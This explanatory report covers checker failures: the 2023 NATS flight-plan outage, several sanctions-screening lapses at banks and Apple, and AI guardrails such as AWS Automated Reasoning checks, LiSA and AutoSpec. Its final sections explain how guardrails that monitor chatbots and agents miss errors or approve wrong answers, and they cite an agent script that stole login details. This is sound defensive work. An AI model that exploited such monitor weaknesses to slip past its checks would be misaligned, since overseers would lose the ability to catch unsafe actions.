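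NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the United Kingdom, used software that extracted the British part of each flight plan and passed it to controllers. On the morning of 28 August 2023, the software received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline's original plan included DVL, the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. Eurocontrol had then added waypoints along the route, as it normally does, including Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL. The two places are about 4,000 nautical miles apart.

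The message to NATS contained both the airline's original plan and Eurocontrol's longer list. The software used the longer list to determine that the flight would enter British airspace at a waypoint called APSOV and leave at SITET. It then searched for both in the original plan. It found APSOV but not SITET, since airlines don't have to include the exit point. The software was built to try the next waypoint beyond the exit in such cases. That was ETRAT, which was also missing, so it tried the one after that, DVL. In the longer list, DVL meant Deauville, but the DVL that the software found in the original plan was Devil's Lake.

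The flight now appeared to leave British airspace before entering it. The software correctly treated this as impossible and shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. A backup system running the same software took over, received the same plan and shut down too. This all took less than 20 seconds.

Staff then had to enter flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 700 to 800 in a busy period. On one of the busiest days of the year, NATS restricted traffic from 11 a.m., began easing the limits at 3:24 p.m. and had lifted them all by 6:03 p.m. NATS found no safety incidents from the failure, but the panel reported that it affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, at an estimated total cost of £75 million to £100 million.

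A checker that refuses anything doubtful can do a lot of damage if it refuses too broadly. One confusing plan stopped the processing of every other plan. NATS defended the design, saying the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. That is a reasonable argument for the first shutdown, but not for giving the same plan to the backup. Frequentis Comsoft, the manufacturer, agreed in hindsight that the design should have prevented this. The plan also stayed at the front of the queue, so the system shut down again each time engineers reconnected it. The engineers did not call the manufacturer for more than four hours. Frequentis Comsoft estimated that it then took less than 30 minutes to find the solution, which was to move the plan into a separate queue.

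The fault was avoidable. A NATS design document had described how to handle duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer mistakenly left that step out of the code. The step would have made the software ignore any matching waypoint that came before the flight entered British airspace. NATS corrected the code within three weeks.

Neither company's tests had revealed the omission. NATS argues that nobody could reasonably have predicted the failure, because it required a combination of six features in one flight plan and the system had handled more than 15 million plans without encountering it. The panel, however, expected the manufacturer to test whether the code followed the design and NATS to confirm it, and recommended that NATS review how it checks software. The panel has the better argument, because testers did not need to predict this flight. They could have read the step about duplicates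 in the design document and written a flight plan that required it. NATS had relied on large volumes of past and simulated flight plans, but even millions of past plans would not have exposed the error if none contained the combination.

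## A bank that screened customers against 39 of 3,088 sanctioned people

For more than five years, Starling Bank checked its customers against only 39 of the 3,088 people on the British government's list of people under financial sanctions. The list was correct, but a setting in the bank's software left out the rest of the names. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British banks, described the fault in its *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling.

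### From the official list to a frozen account

Financial sanctions forbid businesses from handling a listed person's money or making money available to them. Until January 2026, British banks mostly used the Consolidated List, kept by the Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), a unit of the Treasury. OFSI aimed to add new names within one working day of a sanction taking effect and to make all other changes within three.

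The sample entry in OFSI's *Consolidated List and the list of persons named* (2022), a guide to the list's format, describes an invented Dr John Jack Smith. It also lists him as "John Smithe" and "Jimbo", and gives two possible dates of birth. In the spreadsheet version he takes up six rows, one for each combination of name and date. All six have the same Group ID number, so software can link them to one person. The entry also gives his passport number, his address and the scar above his right eye.

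A bank's software compares each customer's name with every name on the list. An exact comparison would miss anyone whose name the bank spells differently, so many systems use fuzzy matching, which also accepts names that are nearly the same. A simple version counts the letters to change, add or remove to turn one name into the other, so the count for "Smith" and "Smithe" is one. If the count is low enough, the software raises an alert, and a member of staff compares the customer's date of birth, passport and address with the entry. If these details match, the bank freezes the account and reports it to OFSI. Otherwise, the reviewer closes the alert as a false alarm.

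Hospitals can match drugs by code, but no single code reliably identifies a person in both a government's list and a bank's records, so screening depends heavily on names. Banks also have to rescreen existing customers because the lists keep changing. In July 2026, the American list gained 178 people and organisations and lost 133, according to *Sanctions in a Snap* (2026), a monthly summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard.

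### The setting at Starling

Starling is an app-based bank with no branches. It grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. From 20 July 2017, a setting limited its customer screening to sanctioned people with UK citizenship or residency, who made up only 39 of the 3,088 people on the list.

The limit could miss sanctioned people living in Britain, though it may have looked sensible for a bank that mainly served people there. An entry records only what governments know about a person. If a sanctioned foreigner moved to London without the authorities noticing, the list would still show a foreign address, and Starling's software would skip the entry even if the bank had the latest copy of the list.

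The bank's compliance staff found the fault on 30 January 2023, during a full review of its sanctions screening. The software had produced no sanctions alerts on individual customers since 1 July 2022. The FCA blames the setting, but the setting was already five years old by then, and the notice gives no reason why the gap in alerts began in July. The reviewers may not have looked further back.

Starling corrected and tested the software on 10 February, then used it to screen all 3.5 million active customers in two weeks. This produced about 48,000 alerts, or one for every 73 customers. Most presumably concerned people whose names only resembled a listed one, but the bank found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account between December 2019 and November 2023.

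### A warning 22 months earlier

The FCA had described much the same limit in a letter to Starling on 11 March 2021. Starling's written policy was to screen customers and payments against the British, European, United Nations and American lists. But the FCA wrote that, in practice, Starling compared customers only with records of people known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling accepted the risk of opening an account for a sanctioned person who had moved to Britain unnoticed, but gave little explanation of why.

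The letter shows that at least some people at the bank knew the software used only part of the list, which makes it harder to see the fault as an unnoticed mistake. They may not have known how small that part was, since "people with links to the UK" sounds far more reasonable than 39 out of 3,088. The FCA advised Starling to bring its policy into line with its practice and to consider whether it should screen against more than the UK list, so the bank could have responded by only rewriting the policy.

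A single test would probably have exposed the fault. If someone had created a dummy customer with a name picked at random from the official list, there would have been a 98.7% chance of no alert, because the software ignored 3,049 of the 3,088 people. Starling had no formal method for testing its screening, either at launch or afterwards, and no record that anyone had tried to test it.

The bank also kept no statistics on alerts. A graph of the kind hospitals use would have shown the months without alerts, though it might not have revealed the fault before those months. No one independent checked the system either. The compliance department did not review sanctions screening until early 2023, although an outside consultancy had pointed out the lack of such reviews in 2021. The internal audit was delayed until the third quarter of 2023.

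Reviewers found several weaknesses besides the setting. Starling rescreened existing customers only every 14 days, an interval it had kept from when it was smaller, and it screened new customers only after they had joined. It left some international payments unscreened and screened the rest with a tool designed to screen customers.

Tests can mislead if they never reach the control they are meant to test. TradeStation, an American online broker, used software to block users in sanctioned places. Willkie (2026), a law firm, reports that the company's internet and cloud providers had been stopping its test attempts before they reached its own systems. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC, 2026), the part of the US Treasury that keeps and enforces the American sanctions lists, reports that customers in Iran, Syria and Crimea could trade for almost a year and that TradeStation agreed to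 pay $1,110,661.

### The repairs and the fine

Starling moved to daily rescreening, bought a new tool for screening payments and set up regular tests. It also began tracking the number of alerts and controlling which version of each list its software used. Outside testers found the customer screening effective in November 2023 and the payment screening effective in March 2024.

Starling also changed its alert system so that it would not miss updates to a list, even when staff had already closed the alert. For example, a reviewer might clear a customer because the listed person has a different date of birth, and the government might correct that date a month later. If the software hides the pair because a reviewer has already cleared it, the correction has no effect.

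The bank then reviewed 3,988,143 payments made since 2017. These set off 795,712 alerts, or about one for every five payments. The review took until September 2024 and found possible breaches, which Starling reported to the authorities.

The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 for the screening fault and for opening 54,359 accounts for high-risk customers after the bank agreed in September 2021 to stop taking them. Outdated data was also part of the second failure, because a control meant to keep out former customers whom Starling had removed over financial crime concerns had not updated correctly, and 294 of them opened new accounts. Nobody had told the engineers who changed the bank's systems about the agreement with the FCA.

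Therese Chambers, a director at the FCA, called the sanctions controls "shockingly lax". Starling Bank (2024) accepted the findings in full and apologised.

### A supplier that rescreened once a month

MidFirst Bank in the United States had the right list and matching that worked, but it misunderstood how often its supplier screened customers. The supplier screened new customers and those whose name or address had changed every day, and everyone else once a month. MidFirst believed the daily check covered all its customers (OFAC, 2022).

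At 12:36 p.m. on 21 September 2020, OFAC listed two people who had accounts at MidFirst. Between 2:00 and 5:48 that afternoon, the bank processed five transactions for them totalling $604,000. Over the next two weeks it processed 29 more, totalling $9,879.02. The supplier reported the match on 5 October. MidFirst also ran its own screening, but that was monthly too and ran on the same day, so it gave no extra protection.

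About 98% of the money had moved within six hours of the listing. A nightly check would have come too late for all of it. To stop the first transaction, MidFirst would have had to rescreen its customers within 84 minutes of the listing. The first hours matter most because people who learn they are under sanctions have a reason to move their money at once. The harm was smaller than the total suggests, since $400,000 of the money moved between one of the two customers' own accounts at MidFirst.

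OFAC formally found a violation but imposed no fine. It declined to set a standard interval for rescreening and said each bank should choose one based on its own risk. MidFirst now rescreens its whole customer base whenever the American list changes. The supplier also began screening all accounts more often.

### Names that did not match

Apple screened its app developers on the day in February 2015 that OFAC listed SIS d.o.o., a Slovenian software company, as a drug trafficker. The screening tool missed the company because Apple's records had the name as "SIS DOO" (the suffix is the Slovenian equivalent of "Ltd"). Apple blamed the difference in capitalization. However, OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019) also prints the list entry as "SIS D.O.O.", in capitals, so the full stops may have mattered as much.

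Apple could have used several details besides the name to match SIS to the list. Its records had the same address for SIS as the list entry. They also had the full name of the company's owner, whom OFAC had listed on the same day, but Apple had recorded the owner as an "account administrator" and its tool screened only people marked as "developers". Apple missed the match for two years and found it in February 2017, after improving the tool. By then, SIS had transferred its apps to two other companies. Apple stopped paying one of them immediately but kept paying the other for several more months.

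Apple agreed to pay $466,912. The company set the tool to allow for variations in spelling, capitals and company suffixes, and began to screen the people and banks that receive payments as well as the developers. It also began to review the tool's settings every year.

Bank of Scotland had a harder case, and OFSI fined it £160,000 in November 2025. In February 2023, a sanctioned man with British citizenship opened an account using a UK passport that spelled his name differently from the sanctions list. OFSI's *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026) describes the differences without giving the name. The forename had one changed letter and one extra letter, the middle name was missing, and the surname had one changed letter. The changed letters were all common alternatives in English spellings of Russian names.

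An invented name shows why this is difficult. If the list has "Yuri Petrovich Yashin" and the passport has "Iuriy Iashin", the two are three single-letter changes apart once the software ignores the middle name. But "Kari Yasin", an unrelated name, is also three changes from "Yuri Yashin", so a bank that allows three would stop an innocent customer as well as the sanctioned man. Storing "Iuriy Iashin" as a known variant would be more precise, as would programming the software to treat "Y" and "I" as interchangeable at the start of a Russian name. OFSI said that fixing either the matching or the list might have prevented the failure.

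The bank also screened customers against a commercial list of politically exposed people, such as ministers and senior officials, who carry a higher risk of corruption. That list included the passport spelling and produced an alert the next day. Nearly two weeks later, a reviewer worked out that the customer was under sanctions but wrongly concluded that Britain had taken him off its list, when only the European Union had. The account received another £75,000 before the bank froze it on 24 February.

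Even perfect name matching can miss a risk that comes from a connection between two names, such as ownership. In March 2026, OFSI fined an Irish subsidiary of Apple £390,000 for paying £635,618.75 to Okko, a Russian app developer. OFSI's *ADI Public Penalty Notice* (2026) explains that the payments broke the rules because a sanctioned company owned Okko. To catch such a payment, a checker needs a second table of who owns what, and that table can also go out of date. Apple's subsidiary relied on an outside company for its screening, but OFSI still held the subsidiary responsible, according to the law firm Duane Morris.

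### False matches and entries for the dead

When a customer has a name like a listed one, the bank may hold a payment or refuse an account until somebody clears the match. Clearing it takes staff time, which can delay reviews of real matches. In 2024, for example, a fault in the screening software at Vanquis, a British credit card bank, mistakenly closed some alerts as duplicates of earlier ones. To repair the damage, the bank generated many alerts for manual review and moved staff to handle them.

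OFSI then listed one of Vanquis's customers under counter-terrorism rules. It had told the bank the day before that a suspected customer was about to be listed, but gave no name. The software raised a correct alert at about 8:30 on the morning after the listing, and the customer withdrew £200 at 9:43. The bank aimed to review alerts within a day, but nobody looked at this one until eight days after the listing. The customer still had access to the account for more than a week, even though the list, the update and the match had all worked. In its *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2025), OFSI judged the breach moderately severe and imposed no fine.

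Official lists themselves cause some false matches. Older entries often lack a date of birth or passport number, which makes it hard for a reviewer to tell whether a customer is the person listed. According to the legal news site JD Supra, "weak" aliases, such as nicknames, can also cause many false matches. In 2022 the UK lists began to show how strong each United Nations alias was. A bank could ignore a weak alias such as "Jimbo" on its own but still use it to support a match on another detail.

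The US Treasury began removing outdated entries from its main sanctions list in May 2026. Its announcement, *Treasury Begins Sanctions Modernization Effort by Removing Outdated Entries*, covered 76 entries, including dead people and scrapped ships. It also reported that new listings had risen from 880 in 2017 to more than 3,000 in 2024, and that businesses had complained about the cost of checking low-risk matches. Treasury removed 84 more entries in July. According to Al-Monitor (2026), 33 of these were related to Iraq and dated from 1991 or 1992.

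The US Treasury's *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* reports that the July round also added missing details to 22 entries and merged 18 sets of duplicates. When a listed person is still dangerous, adding details is better than removing the entry, because it makes false matches easier to dismiss and the real person can still be matched.

Removals from a sanctions list have to pass through the same steps as additions. If a bank's table still includes someone the government has removed, the bank may keep blocking that person from money they are entitled to. OFSI's targets allowed one working day for new listings and three for amendments. Putting new listings first makes sense for security, but it means people who have been removed can expect a longer wait for the update. Staff who look up a removal by hand also have to check which government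 made it, as the Bank of Scotland case showed.

### When the official list moved

At 9 a.m. on 28 January 2026, the British government stopped updating the Consolidated List. Since then, the UK Sanctions List, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), has been the only official source for new British sanctions. The two lists had existed side by side since 2020. Keeping them consistent took work, and the government had to correct discrepancies between them when the format changed earlier.

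The old file is still on its original page for reference, and the old search tool still works, though a notice from OFSI warns that it covers only sanctions made up to 28 January 2026. A bank whose software still loads the old file would therefore get no error message. Its checks would still find everyone listed before the change, so tests with older names would pass. The bank would miss only the people added since, and that number grows over time.

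Some of the other changes could also trip up a bank that had switched to the new list. The changes below come from official guidance, and the failures are ones that could plausibly follow from them:

| Feature of the new list | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| New entries have a "Unique ID" and no Group ID | Software that files entries by Group ID drops new people or merges them into one |
| One person can have several Unique IDs, for different sanctions programmes | The removal of one entry clears a person whom another entry still covers |
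| The list includes people under travel bans and other non-financial measures | The bank freezes accounts that it has no duty to freeze |
| In the XML version, some types of sanction have no yes-or-no field of their own | Software that reads only those fields overlooks them |

The official instructions also appear to contain a mistake. FCDO's *Format guide for the UK Sanctions List* matches each field of the new list to one in the old, but it pairs the new passport number with the old national identification number, and vice versa. OFSI's 2022 guide did not swap them. A developer who followed the newer guide could put passport numbers in the wrong column, and a search by passport number would then find nothing.

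The government took several steps to ease the move. It announced the date on 13 October 2025, 15 weeks ahead, and in December published the new list in three extra file formats so that users of the old list could keep their usual format. The files' web addresses no longer change with each update. The UK government's *Moving to a Single List for UK Sanctions Designations* (2025) explained that the new list already contained every entry in the old one, so banks could switch early without missing anyone. Old Group IDs remain valid indefinitely.

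Data suppliers' arrangements did not always match the government's. OpenSanctions, which sells combined sanctions data, said it would keep the old Group IDs for another six months. A customer who read only the official guidance and kept using those IDs in the supplier's data could have lost the connection in the summer of 2026. The government did advise firms to ask their suppliers how the change would affect them.

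Eight days after the move, the regulator for solicitors in England and Wales published its *UK sanctions screening update* (2026), which reminded law firms to replace any links to the old list. It is too early to know how many businesses failed to switch. OFSI fined Bank of Scotland 33 months after the payments, so a case about the closed list might not become public until 2028 or later.

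## AI guardrails built from a company's written policies

Sanctions lists and navigation data reach a checker as structured entries, one for each person or waypoint. A company's refund policy is usually prose, so somebody has to turn it into rules before a checker can apply it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a guardrail called Automated Reasoning checks that tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from a written policy. It uses language models to do most of the work of turning the policy into rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced the guardrail's general release on 6 August 2025.

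### From a document to a running guardrail

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues), Amazon's own paper on the service, describes what happens after a company uploads its policy document. A language model works through the text in pieces and turns each statement into variables and logical rules. A variable is a fact that differs from case to case, such as the number of days since a purchase. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

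Staff can read the rules in formal logic or in simple "if ... then" English, and the service warns them when rules contradict each other. In February 2026, AWS added links from each rule and variable to the passage it came from (AWS, *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026). The person who wrote the refund policy can therefore check the rules without knowing formal logic. A "fidelity report" also scores, from 0 to 1, how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately they represent it.

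The company then tests the rules. AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends starting with scenarios that the service generates from the rules. A scenario might describe an employee who qualifies for parental leave after three months, and a person says whether that should be possible. Staff also write sample questions and answers, record the result they expect for each, and can save them as regression tests. Since November 2025 the service has also been able to generate them, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025).

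Once the tests pass, the company saves the rules as a numbered version that nobody can alter, and sets the guardrail to use that version. According to AWS's *Deploy your Automated Reasoning policy in your application*, the company must supply a hash when it saves the version. A hash is a short code that works like the checksums on navigation data. It shows that the saved rules are the ones the company tested, but not that the rules are correct.

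When the chatbot answers a customer, three language models separately translate the question and answer into logic. If the translations disagree, the guardrail normally reports that the translation is ambiguous. If they agree, a program called a solver compares the translation with the rules. A result of "Valid" means the answer follows from the rules and the facts the customer gave, and "Invalid" means it contradicts them. "Satisfiable" means the answer could be right or wrong depending on something it leaves out. "Impossible" means the customer's facts contradict each other or the rules. The company's software, not the guardrail, then decides whether to send the answer, rewrite it or ask the customer for more details.

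A solver can catch mistakes that language models overlook. In an example from An and colleagues, a woman over 65 has $35.40 to visit a park in the low season. The normal price with her 40% discount, a processing fee and tax comes to $35.75, so a chatbot tells her she can't afford it. Two Claude models judged this answer correct. The solver found that she could buy $15 of park credit for $9. Using credit cuts her discount to 25%, but the total still falls to $35.34.

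### A refund limit that changes from 30 to 14 days

Suppose an online shop gives refunds on goods in their original packaging for 30 days after purchase. The service turns this policy into two rules:

- If the customer bought the goods at most 30 days ago and has the original packaging, the customer can have a refund.
- If the customer bought the goods more than 30 days ago, the customer can't have a refund.

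A customer who bought headphones 20 days ago and still has the packaging asks for a refund, and the chatbot says yes. The solver searches for a case where the rules and the customer's facts hold but the chatbot's answer is false. It finds none, so the result is "Valid".

On 1 June the shop cuts the limit to 14 days and changes its website, but nobody updates the guardrail. For customers with the original packaging, it now gives these results:

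| Days since purchase | Chatbot's answer | Guardrail's result | Is the answer right under the new policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Valid | Yes |
| 20 | Yes | Valid | No |
| 20 | No | Invalid | Yes |
| 40 | No | Valid | Yes |

The solver's logic is correct in every row. It proves that each "Valid" answer follows from the stored rules, but those rules still contain the 30-day limit. This one outdated entry makes the guardrail approve a wrong answer and flag the right one. The shop's old tests won't catch the error if they use purchases from 10 and 40 days ago, because the two policies differ only between day 15 and day 30.

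The consequences depend on which policy the chatbot uses. If it also has the old one, its outdated answers will pass the guardrail's check, and the shop may learn of the fault only when customers complain about refused refunds. If the chatbot has the new policy, the guardrail will mark some of its correct answers "Invalid". AWS encourages companies to feed such findings back to the chatbot so that it can revise its answer, which here could turn a correct "no" into a wrong "yes". A company that counts its results would at least see a sudden rise in "Invalid" findings, much as hospitals spot faulty alerts from their daily counts.

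The solver's proof does not show whether the company still follows the stored rules. IT Brew (2026) quotes Byron Cook, who leads the AWS group behind the service: "It's still humans making decisions about what should be true".

### Where errors enter

The rules can also be wrong even when the document is current. An and colleagues tested the service on the refund policy of the airline Ryanair, under which passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours. The policy is unclear about whether this includes passengers who waited and took the flight anyway. Only the airline can decide that, so a language model interpreting the policy would be guessing.

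Other errors arise when the language model turns clear text into rules. Early in the Ryanair document, a general statement denies refunds to passengers who didn't travel although their flight operated. A later section makes exceptions, for example for passengers who were denied boarding. The model turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions and the exception into a separate rule. In a test about a passenger who was denied boarding, the two rules contradicted each other and the guardrail returned "Impossible". The contradiction helped the testers find the error. A wrong number in a single rule, such as six hours instead of five, would not have caused a contradiction.

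When language models translate text into logic, they are much better at getting the syntax right than at preserving the meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking AI agents, reports results for two formal languages. In a language for planning problems, 96.1% of translations had correct syntax, but only 24.8% to 34.2% had the right meaning. In a language for rules about time, 44.4% to about 86% had the right meaning, depending on how the researchers resolved ambiguities. AWS uses a different language, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of its service. People can look for errors by reading the rules, but *interwhen* (2026), which describes another method for turning policies into code, notes that this takes expertise and is especially hard when there are many rules.

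*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes an automatic check. A language model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. On Texas traffic and wildlife laws, rules that failed this test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. The method could find where the shop's rules differ in meaning from its document. But it would pass the 30-day rule, because that rule is a faithful translation of an outdated document.

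The guardrail can also misread the chatbot's answer. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* gives the example of "2 years" of service, which a model might store as 2 in a variable that counts months. The remedy is to state the unit in the variable's description. Facts with no variable are harder to notice because the guardrail leaves them out of the proof. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns that a student who wants to hand in homework late with a fake doctor's note might get a "Valid" result if no variable records whether the note is genuine. The findings list any text the models failed to translate, so a developer can check for this.

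Human review helped in the Ryanair study. On 62 test questions, the unreviewed rules approved 11 of 44 correct answers and two of 18 incorrect ones. After several hours of revision, they approved 20 correct answers and no incorrect ones. The sample is small, though, and the reviewers used some of the same questions while revising the rules.

### What "up to 99%" measures

AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025). The company's release announcement describes the same figure as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", which suggests that the guardrail recognizes nearly all correct answers. A later AWS blog post, *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, defines the figure more narrowly, as the share of findings that are correct when the translation into logic is unambiguous. The figure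 therefore excludes cases in which the language models interpret an answer differently from one another.

Amazon's paper reports a similar number for something else. An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. They ran the guardrail three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents, using rules that nobody had reviewed. It wrongly approved an answer in 10 of the 1,689 decisions:

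soundness = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

A guardrail that approved nothing would score 100% on this measure. In the same test, Amazon's guardrail approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 14.9%. About one in 18 of its approvals (10 of 179) was wrong, although that ratio depends on how many incorrect answers the test contained.

An and colleagues argue that a cautious guardrail suits banks and hospitals, where a wrong approval does more harm than a delay. The chatbot can revise an answer that the guardrail doesn't approve, or pass the customer to a person. In a trial with reviewed policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The argument is reasonable for a company that can accept slower answers and has enough staff, because each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average and more than half of the answers still lacked approval after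 three rounds.

None of these tests measures whether the rules are current, because the researchers treated the supplied documents as correct. If a test used the shop's old policy, approving a refund after 20 days would count as a success.

### Updating the rules

AWS relies on customers to notice when a document has changed. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* tells customers to supply the revised document and describe what is different, but mentions no feature that checks the original for changes. The links from rules to passages also point to the copy the customer uploaded, so the 30-day rule could have a perfect fidelity score while the shop's website says 14 days.

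The shop could look for stale rules by running the fidelity report on the new document with the old rules. The refund rule's score should then drop. The overall score might hardly change if only one of hundreds of rules has changed, so staff would need to check the scores for individual rules.

After the shop supplies the new document, staff still have to approve the proposed rules, test them, save them as a new version and set the guardrail to use that version. Until they finish the last step, customers get answers checked against the old version. Automatic deployment doesn't solve this, because AWS's deployment tool installs rules that somebody has exported and doesn't read the source document again. A shop that redeploys its guardrail every night could therefore install the old 30-day rule each time.

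The shop could also choose the wrong kind of update. The service has an import option for adding new material, which merges the new rules with the existing ones. If staff import the new refund policy this way, the 30-day rule stays. If the new document produces a rule that refuses refunds after 14 days, the two rules conflict over a purchase made 20 days ago, and the guardrail returns "Impossible". But if it produces only a rule that allows refunds within 14 days, there is no conflict. The old rule still allows a refund after 20 days, so the guardrail returns "Valid". AWS advises customers to use the service's refinement option for revised documents.

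### Rules refined to pass outdated tests

In June 2026 AWS automated much of this refinement. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), the service can work out what changes the rules need in order to pass a customer's tests. The customer supplies the current rules and at least one source document, and can add written instructions. The software tries a change, simulates its effect on the saved tests and adjusts it if some still fail. It then shows the customer the proposed rules and the test results, and changes nothing until the customer approves. (Some other guardrails revise their rules after mistakes in use, whereas this one relies on tests that people have saved.)

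This makes the tests as important as the document. Suppose the shop has correctly changed its rule to 14 days but kept an old test that expects "Valid" for a refund after 20 days. The test now fails, and the easiest fix for the software is to restore the 30-day limit. AWS acknowledges that refinement can make a rule diverge from its source document, and advises customers to compare fidelity reports from before and after. That comparison should reveal the error if the report uses the new document. But the refinement screen also offers recently used documents, and if an employee picks the old one, the rules, tests and report would all match the 30-day limit.

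AWS tells customers to "Trust Test results over the diff" (the list of changed rules) and says that a change is not a fix if it makes a passing test fail. This is good advice while the policy stays the same, because a test shows what a rule does more clearly than the rule's wording does. But when the policy changes, a correct update should make some old tests fail, so the shop should change the expected results first. It should also add tests for purchases made 14 and 15 days ago, where a mistake in the new limit is most likely to show.

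AWS's demonstration gives another reason to read the changed rules. In one test, the guardrail was supposed to reject parental leave for a part-time employee with eight months of service, but the rules allowed leave for anyone with at least six months. The software deleted that rule and added one that excludes part-time employees, after which all four tests passed. But unless another rule covers full-time employees, the guardrail can no longer prove that any of them qualify. It would then return "Satisfiable" when an answer correctly says that a full-time employee qualifies, and the tests would catch this only if one of them involved such an employee.

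### Checking answers against the document itself

Some checkers don't use stored rules. In RefChecker, a research tool that An and colleagues used for comparison, one language model picks out the claims in an answer and another compares them with the text of the document. Somebody would still have to replace the shop's document, but RefChecker would then apply the 14-day limit to the next answer, with no rules to extract, approve or save.

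The simpler update comes at a cost. An and colleagues gave several checkers the same 1,689 decisions:

| Checker | Correct answers approved, out of 1,131 | Incorrect answers approved, out of 558 |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks, three translations that must agree | 169 | 10 |
| Automated Reasoning checks, one translation | 317 | 27 |
| Three language-model judges that must agree | 366 | 30 |
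| RefChecker | 860 | 137 |

RefChecker approved about five times as many correct answers as Amazon's standard setting, but nearly 14 times as many incorrect ones. Amazon ran this comparison on its own product. The researchers made most of the incorrect answers by altering correct ones, so the results might be different for mistakes that chatbots actually make. The judges and RefChecker used Claude models from 2025, and newer models may do better.

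If a shop changes its refund policy every few weeks, outdated formal rules could cause more wrong approvals than RefChecker's less reliable checks. A bank with a stable lending policy has more reason to take on the extra work of maintaining formal rules, provided someone is responsible for updating the rules and their tests when the policy changes.

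## AI guardrails whose rules are revised from experience

Amazon's guardrail takes its rules from a written policy and changes only when somebody supplies a new document or test. Several systems published in 2026 instead revise a guardrail's rules based on its past mistakes. People mark some of the guardrail's decisions as right or wrong, and software uses the marks to propose new rules. This can fix a faulty rule that nobody suspected, as long as the marked decisions include some of the mistakes that rule caused.

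### Learning from users' reports

Users report a guardrail's mistakes only occasionally, and some of their reports are wrong. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a guardrail can still learn from them. A small language model decides whether to allow each action. At the end of each day, a larger model turns the reported mistakes into at most three general policies in plain English. One was "Sharing general or public information is appropriate even by professionals in confidential roles". When a similar case comes up, the small model receives the policy as guidance.

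General policies can cover cases they shouldn't, so LiSA adds narrower rules wherever similar cases require opposite decisions. For example, it may be fine to mention that a friend attended a lecture if it was a public talk, but not if it was a fringe event. LiSA also holds back a general policy until enough cases support it. Five cases are enough if none contradicts the policy, and about seven if one does.

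The researchers simulated deployments of five or ten days with 50 or 60 cases a day, using three sets of test cases about privacy and harmful requests. They scored the guardrail with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if the guardrail misses dangers or blocks harmless actions. The small model scored 0.818 on its own and 0.962 with LiSA. When the researchers reversed 20% of the reports, LiSA scored 0.917, but it scored 0.854 if it used every policy without waiting for evidence.

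In this simulation, users reported every mistake, including every dangerous action the guardrail allowed. Real users would probably report far fewer of these dangerous actions, just as hospital staff notice wrong alerts more easily than missing ones. A guardrail that learned mainly from complaints about blocked actions could become steadily more permissive. A company could reduce this risk by having staff review a random sample of decisions, including allowed ones.

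### Adding exceptions to an expert's rules

LiSA's policies are advice to a language model, so nobody can be sure how the model will apply them or whether two of them contradict each other. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead revises formal rules, starting with ones that experts wrote by hand. The rules combine yes-or-no tests, such as whether a script contacts an outside server, from a library that programmers supply. *AutoSpec* revises the rules using recordings of AI agents at work, each labelled safe or unsafe.

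In the researchers' example, a rule flags every script that uses the network, including nine safe ones that only download software packages. These false alarms mean the rule is too broad, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. It then finds that the rule missed a script that stole login details, because the script reached the network through another program. Since the rules were too narrow to catch this script, AutoSpec adds a second rule for scripts that read login details and contact an outside server.

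To decide which tests to use, AutoSpec relies on inductive logic programming, a method that searches for the simplest logical statement that is true of one group of examples and false of another. Here the groups are the missed dangers and the false alarms. AutoSpec builds several possible edits from the result, tries each on the labelled recordings and keeps the one with the best F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

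Precision is the share of flagged recordings that really were unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe recordings that the rules flagged. The researchers used 191 recordings of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots:

| Rules | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, expert's rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 31 | 1 |
| Code, after AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2 | 0 |
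| Robots, expert's rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| Robots, after AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

The experts' rules for code blocked too much, and their rules for robots missed two-thirds of the dangers. AutoSpec improved both sets of rules, but its results depended heavily on how the tests were chosen. When the researchers chose them with a simpler ranking instead of inductive logic programming, F1 was only 0.480 for code, worse than the experts' rules, and 0.667 for robots.

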